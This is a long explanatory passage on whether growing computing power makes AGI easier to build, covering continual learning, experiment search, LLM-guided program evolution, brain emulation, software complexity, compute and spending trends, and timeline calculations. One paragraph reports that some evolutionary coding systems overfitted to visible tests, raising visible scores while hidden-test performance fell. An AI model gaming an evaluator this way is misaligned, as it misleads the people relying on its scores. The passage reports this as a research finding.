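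By 2026 he was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example of it. They had gained enormously from training on internet data, but that data is finite. He called synthetic data, which programs generate to get around that limit, "a big mistake", because any such program describes a far smaller world than the real one. By then he and Javed had founded Oak Lab, a company meant to build systems that learn from experience, and were talking to investors, so they had a reason to stress what LLMs lack.

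Javed's most specific claim was that inadequate algorithms are holding back continual learning. A network that updates on a single new example can lose much of what it knew before. He said that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, gets around this by collecting examples from many users and updating its model on a large batch. This is an example of the trade-off claim, since data and computation make up for an algorithm that nobody has perfected. The method doesn't work for a system that has only its own stream of experience to learn from. Sutton is the best-known advocate of computation, but if he and Javed are right, AGI still requires a new idea.

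### Running more experiments

Researchers can also use computing power to test ideas that they couldn't evaluate by thought alone. The designer of the digit network has to choose the step size, the number of intermediate units and the range of the random starting weights. Trying every combination of ten values of each takes 1,000 training runs. At three seconds a run, this takes about 50 minutes, and the designer needs no theory of which settings are best. On the machine that took a month per run, the same runs would have taken about 90 years. Moravec's colleagues were in a similar position when one picture took 44 hours.

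The same reasoning applies to new ideas. If each idea a researcher tries has a probability p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n experiments succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A researcher whose ideas work one time in 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 experiments. A researcher with worse judgement, whose ideas work one time in 1,000, has only a 10% chance, but reaches 63% by running 1,000 experiments. Ten times the computing power therefore makes up for judgement that is ten times worse, which is a much larger benefit than the extra move or so of depth it gives a chess program.

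Running more experiments helps only if the right idea is somewhere on the list. If p is zero, no number of experiments will find it. The combinatorial explosion also returns when many choices have to be made together. With ten settings instead of three, and still ten values of each, the digit network would need 10¹⁰ runs, which would take more than 900 years at three seconds each. Experiments on the largest AI systems take far more computation than three seconds on a laptop, so the supply of compute can limit how many are run.

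Some experiments also depend on things that more computing power can't provide, such as games against chess grandmasters. The full 1996 version of Deep Blue played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. Campbell and colleagues added features to the scoring rule in response to problems they saw in those games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

### Searching for the algorithm itself

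Yudkowsky treats natural selection as the extreme case of trial and error. A program can imitate it by making random changes to a set of candidate programs, scoring the results, keeping the best and repeating. Rerunning the evolution of intelligence this way would take an enormous amount of compute, so practical systems have to find something useful in far fewer trials.

The number of trials a program needs depends heavily on the scoring. Moravec's hypothetical design has 30 two-way choices. Suppose only one combination works. If the score shows only success or failure, the program may need about a billion trials. If it shows how many choices are right, the program can change one at a time, keep each change that helps, and finish within 31 trials. Writing the better score takes insight, because its author has to know what partial success looks like.

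Recent systems also make better guesses about what to change. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes new versions. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores them. The LLM can write a program that searches for a mathematical object instead of proposing the object directly. Ordinary processors then run the search, which costs much less than asking the LLM for every candidate.

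A small version of this loop is now cheap to run. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes one written in about 400 lines of Python that runs on a single machine. In each round, the LLM Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, a scoreboard and a history of the ideas already tried. It then wrote a complete replacement. A separate checker verified the results, and the loop kept the new program only if it improved at least one target. The loop broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways of packing circles into a given shape, for $27.72 in LLM costs.

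That price does not include training the LLM, which relied on a great deal of human work. People also have to set up each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a human programmer supplies the task instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. For circle packing, the evaluator is easy to write because it only has to check that no circles overlap and measure how well they fit.

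Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four such systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 rounds in each run. The most common edit was to retune numbers in an existing program. Structural changes were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program at the end of a run typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the rounds produced programs that did not lead to it.

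Higher scores could also be misleading, because more compute would let a system search harder for programs that score well on a faulty evaluator. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming-contest entries on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted their programs to the visible tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests although its visible score had risen, while another system gained 1,606.

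Better methods can greatly reduce the amount of searching. According to *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), a successor called ShinkaEvolve matched AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result with orders of magnitude fewer evaluations. ShinkaEvolve chooses more carefully which programs to build on and rejects new ones that are too similar to earlier ones. Human insight is therefore still very useful, even in building systems meant to replace it. In broader scientific fields, *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can be the bottleneck, and its DeepEvolve system adds a research stage before the coding.

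A program can also search for part of the learning rule. In the digit network, a person chose one step size for all 79,510 weights. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton proposed giving every weight its own step size and having the system learn them, since nobody could tune that many by hand. He also described continual backprop, a published method that keeps adding units with random weights and uses training to test which are useful. In both cases the computer finds the settings, but a person had to think of the search procedure.

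### Copying a brain

Brain emulation means recording the structure of a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its activity. The programmer wouldn't need to know how the brain solves problems, just as someone can photocopy a letter without knowing the language it's written in.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a useful test because it has only 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. If there are 7,000 connections, and a program updates each of them 1,000 times a second with 10 FLOP, it needs 70 million FLOP a second, which a phone can easily manage. A modeller who didn't know which details of a connection matter could track 10,000 chemical quantities in each one, using 10 FLOP to update each quantity. That would take 700 billion FLOP a second, which one modern graphics chip can still handle. Computing power replaces understanding here, because the modeller doesn't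 have to work out what to leave out.

More computing power can't replace measurement, however, and progress in emulation depends on microscopes at least as much as on computers. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. The detailed model would need starting values for 70 million chemical quantities, and nobody knows how to measure them all in a living worm. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the shortage of measurements would be far greater.

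### Which mechanism needs the least insight?

Brain emulation needs the least insight into intelligence, since a good enough copy of a brain would work even if nobody understood how. Its makers would still need enough neuroscience to know what to record.

Automated algorithm search needs people to supply a starting point and an evaluator to score candidates, and current systems get most of their good guesses from LLMs trained on human work. For AGI, the evaluator would have to reward small steps towards general intelligence without rewarding tricks that only look like it. Writing such an evaluator may require much of the insight that the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

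Learning from data requires an intermediate amount of insight from researchers. They choose the network, the training goal and the examples, and they may still lack an algorithm for continual learning, but one method covers many tasks. Running more experiments requires more insight, because researchers have to come up with every idea they test, and extra computing power only reduces the time they lose on ideas that fail.

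As a route to AGI, the kind of search Deep Blue did needs the most programming, because someone has to write the rules and the scoring for every area where the system has to act.

The order applies to each mechanism on its own, but in practice researchers combine them. Self-play gave Go programs a scoring rule that nobody had to write, which removed one of the two reasons search requires so much insight. Learning a model of the world well enough to plan with it would remove the other. Sutton said in 2026 that he knew of no system that had done this, and Javed limited the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

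## Does software get harder as computers get faster?

In the 1950s, computers were so slow and had so little memory that much of a programmer's skill lay in fitting calculations onto them. Many people expected better machines to solve the problem of programming. Machines did improve, but by October 1968 experts at a conference in Garmisch, Germany, were openly admitting to a "software crisis". In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra blamed the crisis mainly on the power of the new machines. He said programming had been a mild problem when there were a few weak computers, and that gigantic computers had made it "an equally gigantic problem".

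### Faster machines, bigger jobs

Dijkstra reasoned that people attempt more ambitious programs as computers get more powerful. Once computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, programs that nobody had dared to imagine became feasible, and programmers had to write them. A programmer who had once fitted a payroll onto a small machine might now have to write an airline's booking system.

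The payroll program itself had become easier to write, though. The trade-off claim is about a fixed task, and matching human abilities is one, so more computing power could still lower the skill that AGI requires even if Dijkstra was right about the profession. He also gave a minor cause that does affect fixed tasks. The newer machines were harder to handle, because other devices could interrupt a program at unpredictable moments and programmers had to manage several levels of memory. This could make even the payroll program harder to write.

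He expected the crisis to end before the 1970s did, wrongly predicting that better methods would let programmers build the same systems with a few per cent of the labour and virtually no bugs. In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* that a text editor needed 100 times as much memory as the 8,000 or so bytes it had taken 25 years earlier, though it did essentially the same job. Intel's main family of processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, but Wirth thought software had used up the gain. The statement "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster" is now called Wirth's law, although he credited it to someone named Reiser and offered it with a touch of humour.

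Wirth accepted that harder problems need more complex programs. He objected to self-inflicted complexity, which he blamed on vendors who added every feature customers asked for and rushed to be first on the market. To show that it was avoidable, he and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht had written Oberon, a complete system whose core, including an editor and a compiler, fit in less than 200 kilobytes. The work took them about five person-years. So faster hardware allows bloat but doesn't require it, and a disciplined AGI project could keep most of what it gained from a better computer.

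Another of Wirth's points is a bigger problem for the hardware argument. He thought computers had become cheaper mostly because manufacturers got better at duplicating designs, and much less because they got better at designing. Software is all design, and copying it costs pennies. If he was right, we have no reason to expect programming to improve nearly as fast as chips.

Conventional software has developed much as Wirth feared. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024), written in his memory, criticizes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of other people's code. A 350-megabyte package is over 1,700 times the size of Oberon's core.

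In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) gave more technical reasons for what he called a "reverse Moore's Law". He had once owned a laptop that took about an hour to index its files for searching. Ten years later he had a far faster one, but the indexing ran overnight, because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which a computer could read it. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the computer reads it ten times as fast, a full index takes ten times as long.

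Many algorithms make this worse, because doubling the data more than doubles the work. If the work grows as the square of the amount of data, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about 32 times as much data in the same time. Lanier's old files would still have taken less time on the new laptop, so the problem comes partly from the ambition Dijkstra described. But if AGI has to work with far more data than existing programs do, the extra work is part of the fixed task.

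His other main complaint was that software is brittle. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote, and the larger a program gets, the more time its owners spend reconciling pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. He foresaw a future in which hardware keeps improving, software stays mediocre, and almost everyone works in technical support.

### Vinge's logarithmic rule

In slides for a talk twelve years after his forecast of superhuman intelligence, Vinge (2005) considered how it might fail. Maybe, he suggested, the maximum possible effectiveness of software is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware underneath, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. In symbols,

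E = k log₁₀ H

where E is the effectiveness of the best possible software, H is the hardware's and k is a constant. A thousandfold improvement in hardware adds 3k to E, and a millionfold improvement adds 6k. If k is 1 and the best software starts at 10, it reaches 13 after the first gain and 16 after the second. As with the combination lock, exponential growth in hardware yields only steady, linear progress.

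Evidence from chess seems to support him. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 242 Elo points. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add 726 points and a millionfold increase 1,452. Princeton CITP thought it very plausible that designing better machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but acknowledged that nobody can know for sure.

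But whether these returns are poor depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo is itself logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a 726-point lead over the older program means odds of about 65 to one, and a 1,452-point lead means over 4,000 to one. The same record can look like slow, linear progress in ratings or rapid growth in the odds of winning. Vinge didn't define effectiveness, so we can't use his rule to work out whether AGI is a few steps up the scale or hundreds.

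The rule also limits only the best possible software, and real programs may be far below the limit. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Better methods alone would have been enough to reach that level.

Vinge listed signs that would suggest his rule was coming true, including the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware that lagged behind Moore's law. Many large projects have failed, but such projects were already failing in Dijkstra's day. On demand, Thompson and colleagues found that designers in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration had paid to increase their computing power faster than hardware was improving. Vinge still considered superhuman intelligence the most likely future, barring a catastrophe.

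### When understanding is the bottleneck

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the difficulty lay more in science than in programming. They wrote that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, which they called the "complexity brake" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). The brake matters for AI if, as they also claimed, nobody can write the software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition (excerpted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*).

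AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument. Human-level AI needs software, which could come from understanding the brain, duplicating one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of the three by 2045. AI Impacts objected that the case was purely qualitative. Knowing that progress is slow and that much work remains isn't enough to predict whether the work will be finished by a particular date.

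Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise instead, replying that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. His example was poor, because the necessary measurements are hard to take even in a worm. But his general point has held up well, because developers have since trained networks to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without first having a deep theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves could answer that an Olympiad medal isn't AGI, and that getting from there to AGI may still require the theory.

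Economists have measured something like the complexity brake in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. For Moore's law, they held the growth rate constant at about 35% a year, a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided the research spending of semiconductor firms by the wage of highly skilled workers. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so average productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year. By their formula, the next doubling would have taken 36 years if the firms had returned to their 1971 research effort.

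The factor of 18 is uncertain, since other ways of counting the relevant research gave factors from 8 to 352. Even a factor of 8 is a large increase, and it happened in an industry with excellent access to fast computers. Those computers may have limited the increase, but ideas still became harder to find.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to more than 30 million times its original level, so it is unsurprising that doubling it again took more people than doubling the density of an early 1970s chip. This is a fair complaint about the baseline, and it matters for AGI, which might need only a limited number of further ideas. But it doesn't support the claim that software difficulty falls exponentially. If difficulty is to fall by a constant fraction every few years, and part of that fall has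 to come from research, then research has to deliver the kind of steady percentage gain that Bloom and colleagues found takes more and more research effort.

### What learning changes

Machine learning weakens the complaints about code more than it weakens the others. In the digit network, everything specific to the shape of a 7 is in weights that no programmer wrote. A network with ten times as many weights can use nearly the same code. The complexity that Wirth and Lanier worried about still exists, but much of it is now in the weights, where no programmer has to maintain it line by line.

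Lanier had considered this possibility. He imagined a neural network that grew until it could rewrite its own operating system, but he doubted this would happen because, in every example he knew, the parts of a system that could change quickly couldn't change very much. For example, germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Training is a counterexample, since adjusting only a network's weights can make it recognize digits or shoes. Learned systems are also less brittle in his sense, because a smudged 7 rarely makes the network crash.

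A network also needs other code around it. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) repeats an earlier estimate that up to 95% of the code in a mature machine-learning system may be "plumbing and glue", which connects other pieces of software. If the share is that high, halving the other 5% would shorten the whole by only 2.5%. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) found that packaging adds bloat, of the kind Wirth described. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) still lists data, integration and operations as bigger obstacles than the model for companies putting machine learning to use.

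Much of the difficulty comes from data. Ximenes (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, asked nine experienced practitioners which problems lead to costly rework later. They rated 24 as highly relevant, and 14 of those arose while preparing data for training. The sample is small, but the reason is easy to see. If someone changes how a program crops images of digits, the network may start misreading them even though its own code hasn't changed. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020) describes how such changes can spread unnoticed through every system that depends on the model. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary commercial products. A laboratory building AGI might organize its work better, but it would still need the data.

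Dijkstra's minor cause also applies again with larger computers. The trade-off claim depends on a bigger machine being no harder to program, which is doubtful when the machine is thousands of chips working on one training run. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A run on 10,000 chips then loses one about every four and a half hours, and a run on 100,000 loses one every 26 minutes. Engineers have to divide the work among the chips, save the weights often and restart after failures. Using only a few of the chips would avoid this, but it would also give up the computing power that was supposed to make AGI easier to build.

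Dijkstra's main cause also applies, because people give more capable systems longer jobs. If an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs to get 99.9% of steps right, which means making a tenth as many errors. AGI would have to be that reliable in any job where people are. Vinge's rule isn't specific to hand-written code, and learned systems also show diminishing returns as compute grows.

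The remaining difficulty is behaviour that nobody specified. If someone shows the digit network a photograph of a shoe, it will still guess a digit, and nobody decided which one. In a hand-written program, a developer could look for the line responsible, but a network has no such line. Developers usually add examples and retrain the network, which may change answers that used to be right. More computing power lets them run more tests, but only of situations that a person has thought of or a program has generated. Developers have built these networks without the deep understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, but they would need something like it to predict what a network will do in an untested situation.

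## Is computing power still growing exponentially, and what pays for it?

Moravec's argument relied on computing getting about ten times cheaper every five years. AI chips have nearly kept up that pace. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and rises about sevenfold in five. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a gain of about 49% a year over nine years.

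Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate may overstate what ordinary buyers get for their money, because it prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers.

Computing therefore still gets cheaper for anyone who buys chips. But the compute that goes into the largest AI models has grown much faster than 49% a year, and most of that growth comes from bigger budgets.

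### One year's growth, factor by factor

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and their training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Individual models can fall below the compute trend, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did with its smaller training run.

Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and spending by a factor of 3.5, so compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.43. Some of the extra money pays for longer training. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. The remaining factor of 2.5 in spending growth comes from using more hardware at once.

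Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a run that lasts 100 days. A year later, the run lasts 140 days, which would cost $140 million on the same amount of hardware. The developer also uses 2.5 times as many dollars' worth of hardware, which brings the bill to $350 million. Each dollar now buys 1.43 times as much compute, so the total has grown by

1.4 × 2.5 × 1.43 ≈ 5

On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add up, better price-performance accounts for about 22% of the growth and higher spending for the other 78%. The split is approximate because the three rates come from separate estimates.

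A breakdown by physical cause gives a similar result. Using models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. These multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the three. Chip speed contributed the least, and faster chips usually cost more.

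Frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At the rates above, better price-performance accounts for a factor of about 8, and higher spending for a factor of about 1,300. With a constant budget, the same increase would have taken about 26 years.

### From Summit to Colossus 2

Growth in AI supercomputers also depends on spending. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and their power needs 2.0-fold. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

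The performance of the fastest conventional supercomputer grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to specialized chips and to company budgets that grew much faster than government budgets.

| Leading system | AI chips | Speed (Summit = 1) | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, June 2019 | 28,000 | 1 | 13 MW | $200 million |
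| Frontier, June 2022 | 38,000 | 4 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 57 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| Trend extended to June 2030 | 2 million | about 6,000 | 9,000 MW | $200 billion |

Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 57 times the speed of the US government's Summit at 35 times the cost. By these figures, a dollar bought only 1.6 times as much speed as it had six years earlier. This probably understates the improvement, because public projects often get larger discounts. The cost estimates can also easily be off by a factor of two or three. The fitted trends imply that speed per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which is closer to the other estimates.

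The money did buy much more computing power, though. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours instead of two weeks.

Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Pilz and colleagues' trend would have reached the equivalent of only one million H100s by mid-2027. The comparison is loose, because a company may not use a whole data centre as one machine. Looking at a shorter period, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

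Growth across the whole industry is slower. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Counting operations may understate what the chips can do. Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

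### What could slow the growth

The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

More efficient chips slow the growth in power use but don't stop it. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems did 1.34 times as much computing per watt each year. With speed growing 2.5-fold a year, power use still has to grow about 1.9-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.34). If the trend continues, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They thought a 2-gigawatt system was likely feasible in 2028 but expected power to become the main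 constraint after that. Companies can partly avoid this constraint by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. Electricity may therefore limit the size of a single site well before it limits the size of a training run.

An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory mounted close to its processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. According to Epoch AI, this memory and the packaging step that joins the parts limited chip production in 2025 more than the processors did. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports a warning from the investment bank Jefferies that the three remaining global memory suppliers have unprecedented power over prices. If they raise prices, part of the growth in AI budgets will go to more expensive memory instead of more compute.

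The budgets are under strain too. Most of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

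The 70% rise in capital spending also helps explain the growth in chip sales. If spending rises 1.7-fold and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, the money buys 2.5 times as much compute, which is the growth rate Epoch AI measured. This is only a rough check, because capital spending also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

Running out of spare cash doesn't end the growth immediately, because companies can spend more than they earn for as long as lenders and shareholders expect the investment to pay off. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations brought in 30% more (The Next Web, 2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares. FactSet (2026) describes a wider shift among the five firms towards borrowing, new shares and leasing.

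Construction time makes that judgement harder. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If the record keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be about 12 times as high when a site begun today opens. A company that wants to hold the record then has to commit to a site about 12 times the size of the current largest before it knows what models trained on today's machines will earn.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand computing power in steps, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to build. If a tenfold step takes two years, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, but if it takes three years, growth falls to about 2.2-fold.

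The lengthening of training runs may end even sooner. A developer aiming for a fixed release date can start now with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L produces effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. In its calculation, Epoch AI assumed that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, the fivefold growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

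### How long can it last?

Epoch AI's trends page says the growth in computing power appears set to continue through 2030, but its article on lead times predicts a slowdown soon. Pilz and colleagues thought the supply of chips and money could last until 2030 if AI products earned enough to justify the cost. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the raw speed of frontier training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year but predicts that this pace won't last.

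Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when larger sites should open and bring growth back to the trend. A pause before then wouldn't settle whether computing power is still growing exponentially. One of the larger sites, Meta's Hyperion, should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

Financial forecasts point to an earlier slowdown. A chart in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, which must be partly an estimate. Spending then rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If that is right, and chips keep improving by 49% a year, purchases of new compute will grow about 1.5-fold a year after 2027 instead of 2.5-fold. But analysts' recent forecasts have been too low.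 According to The Next Web, their consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

The supply of chips also limits training runs, whatever the budget. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, the run's share of the world's compute doubles every year. That could continue for some time, but not forever. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, could do about 500 times as much. After nine annual doublings, a single run would use all the available compute, but companies would need many of the chips to serve customers long before then.

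### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of a compute slowdown using time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any system doubled about every seven months.

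Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute. If the relation is a power law, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of methods' efficiency)

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm. They put γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute, with the same methods, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The next assumption largely determines the result. Whitfill and colleagues suppose that better methods come from experiments, that experiments are limited by compute alone, and that new methods get harder to find. The efficiency of methods then settles into growing at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth in compute for experiments. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at rate r, the formula becomes

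growth of horizon = γ × (1 + m) × r

Halving r therefore halves the growth of the horizon. Slower compute growth reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Both forecasts start from the trend up to 2025, so a faster trend since then would bring the dates forward.

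To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The law fitted fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top of that range. If the flattening is real, the delays get longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. But the models within each family use the same methods, so this test can't show whether discovering new methods depends on compute.

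Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, with halved compute growth still reducing horizon growth by about 45% if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. AI researchers could change the result much more, because better software might increase their number or ability without new chips. The model assumes this won't happen. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, argues there is a good chance that a lack of compute wouldn't prevent such an explosion.

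### Easier for whom?

Each project has its own dot on the first section's graph, which showed the world as a single dot moving right as compute grows. A company whose budget rises 3.5-fold a year increases its compute at the fivefold rate, while a university with a constant budget increases its compute about 1.5-fold a year. If the university can spend a thousandth of what the largest training run costs today, it will need about 17 years of chip improvements before it can afford the same run with the same methods.

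Ownership has shifted accordingly, with companies' share of AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data rising from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The real shift may be larger, because the data cover only 10–20% of the world's total and companies are more secretive than governments. Universities can rent chips from the companies, but renting more than a few thousand at once can be too expensive for them, even for a short time.

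If more compute makes AGI easier to build, it is therefore doing so faster for a handful of firms than for everyone else. That faster rate also depends on those firms' budgets continuing to grow. If their budgets level off, the compute they buy will grow only as fast as chips improve, and a one-third cut in spending would cancel a year of that improvement.

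## When would computing power reach what AGI needs?

How soon growing compute leads to AGI depends on how much compute AGI needs, which nobody knows. Forecasters have still predicted when AGI will arrive for decades, usually with one simple calculation. They estimate the compute required, lower that estimate each year as methods improve, project how available compute will grow, and find the date when it reaches the required amount.

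### The crossing calculation

Suppose that R is the training compute AGI would take with today's methods, and C is the compute of today's largest training run. Each year C grows by a factor g, and better methods divide R by a factor a. After t years the largest run uses C × gᵗ and AGI needs R ÷ aᵗ. The two are equal when

t = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g × a)

As an illustration, let C be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest estimate that Epoch AI had published as of September 2025. In this example, compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, so the gap shrinks 15-fold a year. The two requirements in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

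| AGI requires | Gap today | Years to close it | Years without algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2,000-fold | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 billion-fold | 7.9 | 13.3 |

The choice of row matters much more than modest errors in the other inputs. The two requirements give dates five years apart, and no experiment can yet show which one to use. By comparison, if the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by three months. If compute grows fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the first date moves by three months and the second by less than nine.

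A wide gap also leaves time for the growth rates to change. If AI budgets stopped growing after five years, leaving only the 49% yearly improvement in chips, the narrower gap would already have closed, but the wider one would take 10.3 years to close instead of 7.9.

### A retina, a brain and a $1,000 computer

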